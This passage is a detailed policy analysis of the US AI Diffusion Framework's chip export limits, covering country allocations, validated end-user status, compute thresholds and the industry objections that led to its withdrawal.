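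A country cap also rewards speed. BIS counted chips when it licensed them, and the review policy did not set up a queue, so the order in which BIS finished its reviews could matter more than the order in which firms applied. A large company with experienced export lawyers could have taken most of a country's allocation before smaller buyers had prepared their applications. It might also have had a reason to buy early to keep chips from its rivals.

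BIS gave every country the same allocation regardless of population, as ArentFox Schiff pointed out. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got the same 790,000,000 TPP as Malta, with a little over half a million. This allowed about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta, so an Indian company would probably have faced far more competition for its country's share than a Maltese one. US partners and allies were among those who protested against the Framework, according to Morrison Foerster.

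An important advantage of the shared limit was that buyers could not get around it by splitting up. Ten shell companies in one country could have claimed ten LPP allowances, but any chips licensed to them would have counted against the same country allocation. To keep the country's total correct, BIS needed to know where the chips were going but not who owned each company.

A buyer could instead have escaped the limit by spreading its orders across countries. A company with subsidiaries in Brazil, India and Poland could have applied in all three, and the Framework set no limit on the total that one company could obtain under licenses. Splitting orders would have been a real drawback for a company training AI models, because chips scattered over three countries are less useful than a single cluster, but much less of a drawback for a smuggler.

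BIS wrote in the preamble that the allocations were meant to limit the risk of diversion and to encourage companies to seek validated status. The second aim helps explain why BIS accepted a limit that could turn away harmless buyers. A company that had outgrown its country's allocation, or feared that others would use it up, could avoid the limit by meeting BIS's security standards. The allocation was meant to push anyone who wanted a large cluster to accept those standards, but it would also have put pressure on medium-sized buyers, such as the third Brazilian firm, which might have wanted too few chips to justify the expense.

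### The lighter duty for listed allies

Buyers both located and headquartered in listed allied countries faced neither kind of limit. They bought under License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), and the volume they bought affected only whether BIS received their paperwork.

Before the first shipment, the seller had to obtain a signed certification from the company that would own the chips. The buyer signed it once, not for every order. In it, the buyer agreed not to do any of the following without BIS's permission:

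- put the chips to a use, or pass them to a user, that part 744 of the EAR prohibits;
- pass them to a company located or headquartered outside the listed allies;
- rent them to such a company for training an AI model above the Framework's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The seller then had to notify the buyer in writing with each shipment that the chips were being exported under AIA. For most buyers, the seller just kept the certification on file, but it had to email the certification to BIS if the buyer was receiving a cumulative total of 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

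Reaching that total did not trigger a review. The seller did not have to wait for an answer, and the buyer could order another 16,000 chips, or 160,000, on the same certification. BIS would have learned who the largest buyers were and had their promises on file, but not how many chips they held, because the certification did not include a quantity.

A German company could have bought more than nine times the LPP limit before BIS received even a copy of its certification. A purchase of that size in a middle-group country would have needed a license and used almost a third of the country's allocation.

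BIS drafted this reporting duty loosely. The seller had to send the certification before the "initial" shipment, but the duty depended on a cumulative total that a buyer might reach only years later. A German company that ordered 5,000 H100s at a time, for example, would pass the threshold with its fourth order. The sensible reading is that the certification was due before that fourth shipment, but the regulation does not say so.

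AIA also did not specify whether purchases from different sellers counted together, or over what period. For LPP, BIS counted shipments from all sellers in a calendar year. If each seller had counted only its own sales under AIA, a company could have bought 15,000 H100s from each of three suppliers without any supplier sending the company's certification to BIS.

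## How did validated status for large data centers work?

A company that wanted a large cluster in a middle-group country could avoid the country allocation by becoming a validated end user (VEU). In exchange, it had to meet security standards, stay within its own volume limit and report regularly to the US government.

### The program of October 2024

BIS had run a validated end-user program for companies in China and India since at least 2007. In October 2024 it extended the program to data centers (Federal Register, 2024). The new authorization covered countries where exporting advanced chips already required a license, such as the United Arab Emirates, but excluded countries under a US arms embargo.

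Applicants had to submit their security plans, a list of current and potential customers, and an estimate of how much computing power each type of use would need. The End-User Review Committee decided each case. Its members are officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, and Commerce chairs it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The committee would also consider whether the host country's government had promised the United States that the technology would be safe there.

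Approved companies had to admit US inspectors and report twice a year on their chips, their customers and what each customer used the computing power for.

The 2024 program had no fixed volume limit. BIS planned to write conditions into each approval letter according to the risk, such as a promise not to provide computing power above certain thresholds to "entities or countries of concern".

### Universal and national status

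Three months later, the Framework divided the program in two. Universal status (UVEU) was for companies from listed allies, and national status (NVEU) was open to companies from the middle group as well. AGORA's copy of the rule shows the main differences:

| | UVEU | NVEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed ally | Companies from anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5 |
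| Where it was valid | Everywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5 | One country per approval |
| Volume limit | Percentages of the company's total computing power | A fixed TPP figure per company in each country, rising until 2027 |
| Time for a decision | 30 days from a complete application, "as appropriate" | Not specified |
| Conditions for approval | The standard list only | The standard list, plus others depending on the country |
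| Customer list for BIS | No | Yes, with the application and twice a year |

A US cloud company with universal status could have built data centers in Brazil, India and Poland under a single approval. It would have had to notify BIS 180 days before any chips went to a new site. An Indian company with the same plans would have needed three national approvals.

The rule was inconsistent about what an NVEU applicant needed from its host government. Section 748.15 of the EAR said that the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before granting the status. Supplement no. 10 to part 748, which contained the conditions for both statuses, required an arrangement between the two governments. On the stricter reading, a Polish company could have met every security standard and still had to wait for Poland and the United States to agree on an arrangement. If either government later ended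 the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status.

### Data centers run by several firms

One company may own a data center building while others guard it, own the chips inside, manage the cybersecurity or rent the computing power. BIS said in its published answers to questions about the Framework that the owner of the chips was responsible for the application.

If another company operated the chips, it needed the same type of status as the owner. Joint owners and operators of an NVEU data center were supposed to apply together. Other firms, such as a landlord or a security contractor, did not need status. But if the applicant itself could not vouch for such a firm's part of the work, it had to name the firm to BIS and obtain signed certifications or written assurances from it.

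These requirements would have complicated some ordinary business arrangements. Suppose a US company owned chips in São Paulo and paid a Brazilian firm to run them. The Brazilian firm could not have obtained universal status because neither it nor its parent was based in a listed ally. The US company would have had to run the chips itself, hire an operator from a listed ally, or give up universal status for that project and apply with the Brazilian firm for national status.

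### Limits on universal status

BIS limited the share of their computing power that UVEU companies could place abroad. A company's total computing power included every advanced chip that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere in the world. Only US companies had to keep a minimum share in the United States.

For a US cloud company that owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the limits work out as follows:

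| Location | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 |
| All listed allies, including the United States | At least 75% | 750,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 7% | 70,000 |

Suppose the company wants 600,000 in the United States, 200,000 across Germany and Japan, 80,000 in India, 60,000 in Brazil and 60,000 in Poland. It meets the US minimum, and its middle-group total of 200,000 is below the limit. But India would have 8% of the company's computing power, so the plan fails.

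The company could move 10,000 of the Indian chips to another country, or it could keep all 80,000 in India and bring India's share down to 7% by adding about 143,000 elsewhere. Once a company had reached the limit in one country, each further chip there required about 13 more elsewhere. It would also have needed at least four middle-group countries to use its full 25%, since three countries at 7% total only 21%.

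Percentage limits do not become outdated as chips improve. A company that doubled its computing power could have doubled the amount it had in India without BIS changing the rule. However, these limits restrict where a company puts its chips more than how many it has. A company with 10,000,000 H100-equivalents could have placed 700,000 in one middle-group country, 14 times that country's allocation for licensed sales.

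The wording left some doubt about when a company would break a limit. BIS tied the US minimum to the dates of the company's regular reports, but it was less clear whether those dates also applied to the other two limits. A company that retired old chips at home could have exceeded 25% without sending any chips abroad. Since the limits restricted what a company could "transfer or install", the company would probably have broken them only when it next added chips in the middle group.

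The limits applied only to companies that chose universal status. A US company that built only in the United States and other listed allied countries could instead use the license exception for those countries, which would have allowed it to keep most of its computing power in Norway.

### The schedule for national status

An NVEU company had a separate limit for each country in which BIS had approved it. Like the country allocation, it was cumulative. It rose as follows:

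| Period | TPP per company in each country | H100-equivalents (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
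| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

By 2027, national status would have allowed much more computing power in one country than universal status would have for most companies. The US company in the example could have had 70,000 H100-equivalents in India, while an Indian competitor with national status could have had 320,000. To match that under the 7% limit, the US company would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide. It could have applied for national status in India, but only if it gave up universal status, because the percentage limits covered all the chips owned by a company with universal status.

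BIS did not limit the number of NVEU companies in a country or one company's total across several countries. Four Indian companies could together have installed 1,280,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, on top of the 50,000 available under India's country allocation. The End-User Review Committee's decisions would therefore have affected a country's total computing power more than any figure in the schedule.

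### The conditions in supplement no. 10

Both types of company had to meet the conditions in supplement no. 10, many of which concerned links to China and other arms-embargoed countries. A company could have no ties to those countries' military or intelligence services, including joint research. It had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from firms based there, and to tell BIS about any joint ventures with them. It also had to report investments from those countries, except very small stakes in companies listed on an ally's stock exchange.

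The data centers themselves had to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest standard that the US government applies to ordinary commercial cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS added some detailed physical requirements:

- no windows in the core server areas;
- a roving guard patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
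- measures to detect tampering with the chips and to prevent anyone from seizing them.

Companies had to vet everyone who could enter the data center unescorted. They were supposed to exclude people who had worked for the government or military of an arms-embargoed country, or for a company on a US blacklist. Former employees of other Chinese companies needed additional checks. Companies also had to keep the weights of the most advanced AI models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave, so that a thief could not copy the weights quickly.

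Shipments needed a documented chain of custody, and the company had 30 days to report a theft or loss. NVEU applicants also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from nearby secure servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within about 150 kilometers of the server. A slow reply is less informative, because a congested network can also cause a delay.

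One condition restricted how companies could use their chips. Without permission from BIS, they could not train an AI model above the Framework's threshold of 10^26 operations in a middle-group country, or rent out chips anywhere for a middle-group customer to train one. They could fine-tune such a model (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations, and they could run finished models for customers.

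This training ban mattered because the volume limits were far too high to prevent such training. At their theoretical speed, 320,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days. BIS was prepared to let a middle-group company own enough chips to train a frontier model, and relied on the company's promise not to train one.

### Screening the data center's customers

Validated companies were responsible for checking their own customers. They had to make sure no one used their chips for purposes prohibited by part 744 of the EAR, for the military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, or for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance. They had to monitor for these uses continuously, log how customers used their systems, keep records for five years, and show them to BIS on request.

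BIS itself would have received less information about customers than under the 2024 program:

| | 2024 program | NVEU | UVEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list with the application | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer list in half-yearly reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of each customer's use | Yes | No | No |
| Description of the company's overall use of its computing power | Yes | No | No |

None of the three required the company to report how much computing power each customer rented, although a description of use under the 2024 program might have included it. An NVEU report could have listed a hospital renting 8 chips next to a startup renting 20,000 without showing the difference in volume. BIS could have asked for the underlying records, but it would first have needed a reason to look at the startup.

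The conditions also did not set a volume above which the company had to check a customer more closely. The only quantitative test for customers was the training threshold, which a cloud company may find hard to apply. The company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the number of operations. But it may not know whether the customer is training one large model or many small ones, or is also using other cloud companies.

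### Did more volume come with more verification?

The Framework was meant to let companies buy more chips in exchange for closer scrutiny. A small buyer could get about 1,700 H100s a year with only a certificate, while a company that wanted hundreds of thousands had to let the US government examine its owners, suppliers, staff and buildings. The principle is sensible, since the most thorough checks are justified only for buyers who could do the most harm, but the Framework's detailed rules followed it only partly.

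In the first quarter of 2025, an NVEU company could have at most 40,000 H100-equivalents in a country. A single company buying under ordinary licenses could have used the country's whole allocation of 50,000, and the regulation did not require it to meet any of the conditions in supplement no. 10. The NVEU limit rose above the standard country allocation in the second quarter. If the host government had doubled its allocation by giving security assurances, the NVEU limit would not have exceeded it until 2026.

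Companies could also receive the chips before the main safeguards were in place. In the Framework, BIS gave them until 15 January 2026 to comply with the paragraphs on data center security, AI cybersecurity and staff vetting. An NVEU company could have installed 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 by promising to meet those standards later. The delay was probably unavoidable for the program to start quickly, because a company cannot rebuild its data centers in a few weeks.

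Once a company had validated status, the standard conditions no longer depended on volume. An NVEU company with 3,000 chips had to meet the same standard conditions as one with 300,000. BIS could add conditions for national status, but it based these on the location's risks rather than the data center's size.

The amount of verification depended on nationality as well as volume. UVEU companies generally faced less scrutiny than NVEU companies, even though many would have been far larger. BIS did not ask them for customer lists and promised not to attach conditions to their initial approval. It evidently trusted companies from listed allies more, and could expect help from their governments if something went wrong.

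The reports on chips would have been more useful than those on customers. Companies had to account twice a year for the chips they had bought, moved, installed and lost. BIS could have compared these figures with suppliers' records and then inspected the sites. Such checks suit cases like that of the cloud company Megaspeed, where Nvidia could not locate all the chips. They would not have revealed a company that kept all its chips in place and rented them to a prohibited customer through a front.

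Supplement no. 10 required companies to report to BIS the number of chips installed at each facility, but it excluded facilities in "countries not listed in paragraph (a)", which means the middle group. Read literally, the rule required a site-by-site count for Germany and Japan but not for India or the United Arab Emirates, where diversion was a greater concern. This was almost certainly a drafting mistake. BIS would still have had some figures for those countries, because other provisions required an inventory and a breakdown of the company's total computing power.

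### What companies gained and what it cost them

The Framework made licensing easier for large chip orders mainly when the buyer had validated status, though the White House described it as making licensing easier for large and small orders alike. Suppliers of validated companies no longer had to apply for a license for each sale, attach a purchase order, or ship within a year. NVEU companies also knew their limits through 2027, so they could plan a data center without worrying that a competitor would use up the country's allocation first.

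Applying carried little legal risk, because a company that BIS turned down could still buy chips under ordinary licenses. But validated status was less flexible in some ways. A UVEU company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips could go to a new site and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS could also impose new conditions at that point. For a single modest data center, an ordinary license might have been quicker.

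There is no good estimate of what compliance would have cost. In the Federal Register notice for the 2024 program, BIS expected ten applications and estimated that the paperwork for each would take 29.4 minutes, or about five hours in total. The 29.4 minutes was its standard figure for submissions through its online filing system. That figure excluded the work of securing a data center, and the Framework's requirements were more demanding than those of 2024.

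The expense would have varied greatly between companies. A large US cloud provider that already sold FedRAMP High services to the government had many of the controls and assessors in place, but would still have had to extend them to its foreign sites. A Brazilian company might have had to start from nothing, replace Chinese networking equipment and hire an assessor accredited by a US government program.

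Much of this expense would have been about the same for a small data center as for a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the security work cost $50 million. At the price Anthropic gave for H100s, roughly $23,500 each, 320,000 chips would cost about $7.5 billion, and the security work would add less than 1%. It would add more than 40% to the cost of 5,000 chips. Smaller companies might therefore have preferred to stay with ordinary licenses and compete for the country allocation.

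### Whether anyone obtained the status

It is unclear whether any company obtained either status. Companies could apply as soon as the rule took effect on 13 January 2025. To prepare for shipments to validated data centers, the government added separate codes for UVEU and NVEU sales to the US export filing system (*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, 2025), but exporters may never have used them.

Companies had little time to obtain validated status, because Commerce announced exactly four months after the rule took effect that it would not enforce the Framework. BIS could have approved a UVEU application in that period if it had kept to its 30-day target. An NVEU approval was less likely, especially if it depended on an agreement with the host government. BIS normally publishes the names of validated companies in supplement no. 7 to part 748, but a company could start receiving chips based on its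 approval letter before its name appeared there.

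## Where did the thresholds come from, and how quickly would they have aged?

BIS explained what the Framework's main volume limits were for, but it published no calculation behind any of them. In the preamble, BIS gave these reasons:

| Limit | BIS's reason | Published calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year (LPP) | "Well below" the amount needed to train the most advanced models | None |
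| 790,000,000 TPP per country | Enough to develop any AI model "short of the frontier" | None |
| 633,000,000 to 5,064,000,000 TPP per NVEU company in each country | About 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models | A brief description of the method, without data |
| 25%, 7% and 50% for UVEU companies | None for these particular shares | None |
| 3,200,000 and 253,000,000 TPP for reports to BIS | None for these particular figures | None |

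For the NVEU limits, BIS wrote that it had made "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of how fast those clusters would grow over three years. It did not publish that analysis or its growth forecast.

The White House justified the country allocation differently, saying that 50,000 GPUs would let US technology serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Those customers mostly run finished models. A limit based on their needs would probably have varied with a country's population, but the allocation was the same everywhere.

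The drafters probably started from round numbers of H100s, because every NVEU limit is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP and the country allocation is exactly 50,000 times 15,800 TPP, and both figures are close to the TPP of one H100. But this does not explain why BIS chose 50,000 chips instead of 30,000 or 100,000.

The NVEU schedule also gives a rough idea of how large BIS expected frontier clusters to be. If each limit matched the frontier cluster of a year earlier, BIS expected leading developers to need about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. Because the limit stayed at 320,000 throughout 2027, its lag behind the frontier would have grown from about 12 months to about 21 by the last quarter of that year.

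Outside analysts had to work from the same short explanations. Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which the research organization RAND published the day after BIS issued the rule, explained that the government was using computing power as leverage over how AI spreads, a rationale that would fit a wide range of limits. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the objective as keeping the whole middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, but BIS had specified that gap only for NVEU companies.

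### The line at 10^26 operations

BIS explained its threshold for AI models more fully than its chip limits. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and it used the same threshold to restrict what validated companies could train. It chose training operations because they were "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

BIS gave two reasons for the threshold. Models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS knew of no open-weight model (one whose weights are published for anyone to use) above the threshold. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the threshold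 at about twice the training compute of Llama 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta.

The first reason is much better supported than the second, because it rested on which models already existed, while the second was a forecast. BIS published no evidence that the danger rises sharply at 10^26. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) had already questioned whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

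### What the chip limits would have let a developer train

The chip limits are in TPP, which is a rate, so comparing them with 10^26 requires assumptions about a training run. Suppose that a developer trains with 16-bit numbers for 90 days, and that its chips average 40% of their advertised speed. For the LPP allowance:

1. Dividing 26,900,000 TPP by 16 gives about 1.7 million trillion operations per second, or 1.7 × 10^18.
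2. At 40% utilization, this falls to 6.7 × 10^17.
3. Over the 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, the total is about 5.2 × 10^24 operations.

The same steps give these results for the other limits:

| Limit | TPP | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPP allowance | 26,900,000 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 4.7 years |
| Reporting threshold for allied buyers | 253,000,000 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 183 days |
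| NVEU, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 73 days |
| Country allocation | 790,000,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 59 days |
| NVEU, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 | 9 days |

The LPP allowance fits BIS's description, since a 90-day run on those chips would have reached only about a twentieth of 10^26 operations. The country allocation fits less well. BIS had said it would stop short of the frontier, but a company that bought all of it could have trained a model above 10^26 operations in two months.

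BIS may have expected several companies to share each allocation, or the frontier to move quickly beyond 10^26. Its schedule supports the second explanation, because the country allocation was about 42% of the frontier cluster BIS seems to have expected for early 2025 and about 16% of the one for early 2026.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. A buyer that ran its LPP chips for a year instead of 90 days would reach 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Training with 8-bit numbers would double every total in the table, if the developer could use them without making the model worse.

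The assumed utilization is 40% of the advertised speed, a speed no one achieves in practice. According to Patel and colleagues, an H100 runs more than 25% below it even on repeated matrix multiplication, the task that suits the chip best. Precision and utilization together make a fivefold difference, so the LPP allowance would take 4.7 years to reach 10^26 operations under the assumptions used here, but only about eleven months at full 8-bit speed.

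Developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that 40% of all AI compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. If a company with a country's whole allocation used 40% of it for one 90-day run, it would reach only 6.1 × 10^25 operations, which is below the line. BIS could not have told from sales records how a buyer divided its chips between these uses.

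### How far the frontier would have moved

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 30 trained with more than 10^25. By their figures, frontier training compute had grown by a factor of four to five each year over the previous decade. If the largest run at the start of 2025 used 10^26 operations, then at that rate the largest run at the start of 2027 would use between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27.

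A 90-day run on a full country allocation would then be 6% to 10% of the largest run, and 1% to 2.5% a year later. These figures are only extrapolations, and they may understate the gap because two models had already passed 10^26 by April 2025.

The country allocation might still have been ample for other purposes. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* estimated that all of Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026. One country's allocation was about 40% of that.

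### How many chips would have fit under each limit

As chips improved, each limit would have admitted fewer of them. The B200 and GB300 are Nvidia products from the generation after the H100:

| Limit | H100 (15,832 TPP) | B200 (36,000 TPP) | GB300 (60,000 TPP) | Projected 2027 chip (about 124,000 TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice under LPP | 202 | 88 | 53 | 25 |
| LPP allowance | 1,699 | 747 | 448 | 220 |
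| Reporting threshold for allied buyers | 15,980 | 7,027 | 4,216 | 2,000 |
| Country allocation | 49,898 | 21,944 | 13,166 | 6,400 |
| NVEU, 2027 | 319,858 | 140,666 | 84,400 | 41,000 |

The last column follows a projection by CSIS, which used Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, or grows by about 44% a year. CSIS warned that chips could improve faster or more slowly. One forecast that Kumar and Manning drew on assumed growth of 65% a year, which would shrink the numbers faster.

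The 13,166 GB300s have almost exactly the same total TPP as the 49,898 H100s, so the smaller number of chips does not mean less computing power. As Patel and colleagues argued, a fixed limit constrains a country by freezing its computing power while other countries keep adding more. They estimated that a cluster large enough to use up a country's allocation would cost about $1 billion.

Equal TPP does not guarantee equal training performance either. When a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. The GB300's TPP of 60,000 is based on its 4-bit speed, about 15,000 trillion operations per second. Its 16-bit speed is about 2,500 trillion, which would give a TPP of only 40,000. A country that filled its allocation with GB300s could therefore do about a third less 16-bit training than one that filled it with H100s.

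### Why the same computing power becomes more capable

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) modeled how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to acquire the capability.

As an illustration, if the operations needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run of 5.2 × 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of 1.4 × 10^26 at the start. A buyer using one LPP allowance could then train a model as capable as those the 10^26 line originally covered.

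Volume limits would probably not have slowed this process much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much hardware developers had used to produce past algorithmic advances. Even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the advances in its catalog.

A fixed TPP limit therefore becomes stricter relative to the frontier and looser relative to any fixed level of danger. BIS would have had to raise its limits over time to keep buyers a set distance behind the leading developers, but lower them to keep a particular capability, such as help with building biological weapons, out of reach. It justified its main chip limits by comparison with the frontier, which favors raising them, but it also justified the Framework as a whole by specific dangers, including chemical and biological weapons.

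### Ways to keep a threshold current

The Framework used several methods to update its limits. The NVEU limits rose on a published schedule, which BIS said would give industry predictability, but the schedule's accuracy depended on a forecast made in early 2025. The percentage limits for UVEU companies needed no forecast.

The threshold for model weights could rise automatically. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that no one would bother to steal a model weaker than one anybody could download. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt.

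This method tracks what is already available, but it gives some control over US policy to whoever publishes open-weight models, including Chinese companies. It also requires estimating how many operations it would take to match a given model, which is harder than counting the operations in an actual training run. Developers could make the estimate themselves or ask BIS for a ruling.

Kumar and Manning examined a different moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They expected the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 to grow from two in April 2025 to between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. They based these forecasts on a database of notable models, so the true numbers could be higher. A moving threshold keeps a regulator's workload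 stable, but it stops covering older models that may be just as dangerous as before.

BIS left the country allocation for the years after 2027 to its annual reviews, citing changes in national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry. In the preamble, BIS said the licensing policy would continue unless it changed the regulation. But the 790,000,000 TPP figure covered only 2025 to 2027, so it is unclear what limit would have applied in January 2028. BIS scheduled no review of the LPP allowance, which would have stayed at 26,900,000 TPP a year unless amended.

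BIS had updated performance limits by regulation before. Its 2016 rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, raised the limit for high-performance computers after a group of exporting countries agreed to the change. The president reported the new level to Congress on 1 June 2016, and BIS published the rule on 20 September. BIS also had to change the figure in several other provisions, including a license exception and its reporting requirements. Updating the LPP allowance would also have required changes in more than one place, though fewer of them, because the figure appears in several paragraphs of section 740.29.

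The law lets BIS issue such rules without consulting the public first, so agreement between departments would probably have taken longer than the formal procedure. BIS could also have used its discretion in individual cases, for example by doubling the allocation of a country that gave security assurances. Such decisions are quicker than rewriting a regulation but harder for companies to predict.

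The government later decided case by case whether to restrict some AI models, instead of using a compute threshold. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Naming models lets officials respond to what a model can do, but a developer cannot tell in advance whether its next model will need a license.

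### TPP compared with other units

Chip counts are easier to understand and inspect, but a limit on the number of chips becomes looser as chips improve. If the Framework had allowed each country 50,000 chips of any type, a country could have bought 50,000 GB300s, which equal about 190,000 H100s. Buyers would also have had a reason to choose the most powerful chips available, an incentive that a limit set in TPP removes.

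Adding up chips' total processing performance (TPP) also makes it harder to avoid a limit by buying weaker chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a cluster of Nvidia's B30A chips would cost only about 20% more than a cluster of the more powerful B300s with the same TPP and memory bandwidth. A rule that applied only to individual chips would not cover such a cluster if each chip fell below its threshold.

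The Framework had this weakness for chips below the control threshold. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gave the example of Nvidia's H20, which did not count toward the country cap. Gaming chips could also be exempt from the volume limits under a separate exception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equated 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s, so about 5,150 of them would match a full LPP allowance. Linking that many gaming GPUs into one efficient training cluster would be difficult, but many smaller tasks do not need one.

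TPP also doesn't measure memory. The H100 and H200 contain the same processor, so they have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory and runs trained models better, according to the Institute for Progress. The LPP allowance would have covered 1,699 of either chip. Leaving out memory matters little if the only concern is the number of operations in a training run, but it matters more if the concern is how many users or AI agents a cluster can serve.

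BIS did set a figure for memory bandwidth in its review of notifications for less powerful chips bound for embargoed countries. Officials were to check the size of the data center and whether a chip exceeded 2,800 TPP or 1,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

BIS's first test for advanced chips, in 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of links between chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to the controlled A100 and H100 but had slower links. Chinese customers could therefore keep buying almost the same computing power. The Framework's test no longer included link speed.

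A rule with two measures works better if exceeding either one triggers it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit but stay well below the computing limit. A chip designer could not avoid the rule by weakening only one feature, but every buyer and seller would have to track two totals.

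A limit on total operations would measure training more directly than any of these units, but a chip seller cannot observe how long or how heavily a customer uses the chips. The convenience of TPP probably outweighs its inaccuracy for a rule about sales.

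## Who objected, and why was the Framework withdrawn?

Opposition to the Framework began before BIS published it. On 19 December 2024, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, attacked a draft in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024). Within a month, chip companies, trade associations and the European Commission had criticized the rule too. The public docket, BIS-2025-0001, contained 67 comments by 17 May 2025, according to BIS (2025).

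Some critics opposed the hard ceilings, beyond which BIS would have refused a sale. Others objected to sorting countries into groups, or to how BIS had prepared the rule. Screening by volume is a separate idea, because a larger order can prompt closer checks without ever being refused. The objections therefore count against volume tiers only as far as they concerned screening.

### Chinese suppliers

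Companies argued most often that the caps would push foreign buyers toward Chinese chips. Glueck called the country quotas the worst part of the draft because they were based on the assumption that buyers had no other supplier. AI chips work in large groups, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He argued that Chinese companies could offer these weaker chips at subsidized prices, as Huawei had done with telecom equipment. In a later post, *America Last* (2025), he added that unmet foreign demand would help finance China's chip industry and reduce the subsidies Beijing had to provide.

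Microsoft's February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, compared the danger to China's rise in 5G networks. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) warned of lost markets in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that critics also pointed to drones, since Chinese drones had spread around the world after the United States limited its own exports. Microsoft, Oracle and SIA's members all stood to lose sales. Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power abroad, and SIA's members account for 99% of the US chip industry's revenue.

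In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%. He cited a newspaper article but showed no calculation. The figure is hard to reconcile with the published rule, which set no limit for buyers in listed allies and let every middle-group country import tens of thousands of H100s.

The main reply was that China had few chips to sell. To replace American chips abroad, Chinese manufacturers would have needed a surplus after supplying their own country. Glueck did not estimate that surplus in any of his three posts, and neither Microsoft nor SIA did so in their statements. The defenders' figures concern production and quality:

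- In its docket comment, Anthropic cited research that only 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out free of defects, with no improvement between 2020 and 2025.
- By Anthropic's figures, the newer Ascend 910C does about half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200.
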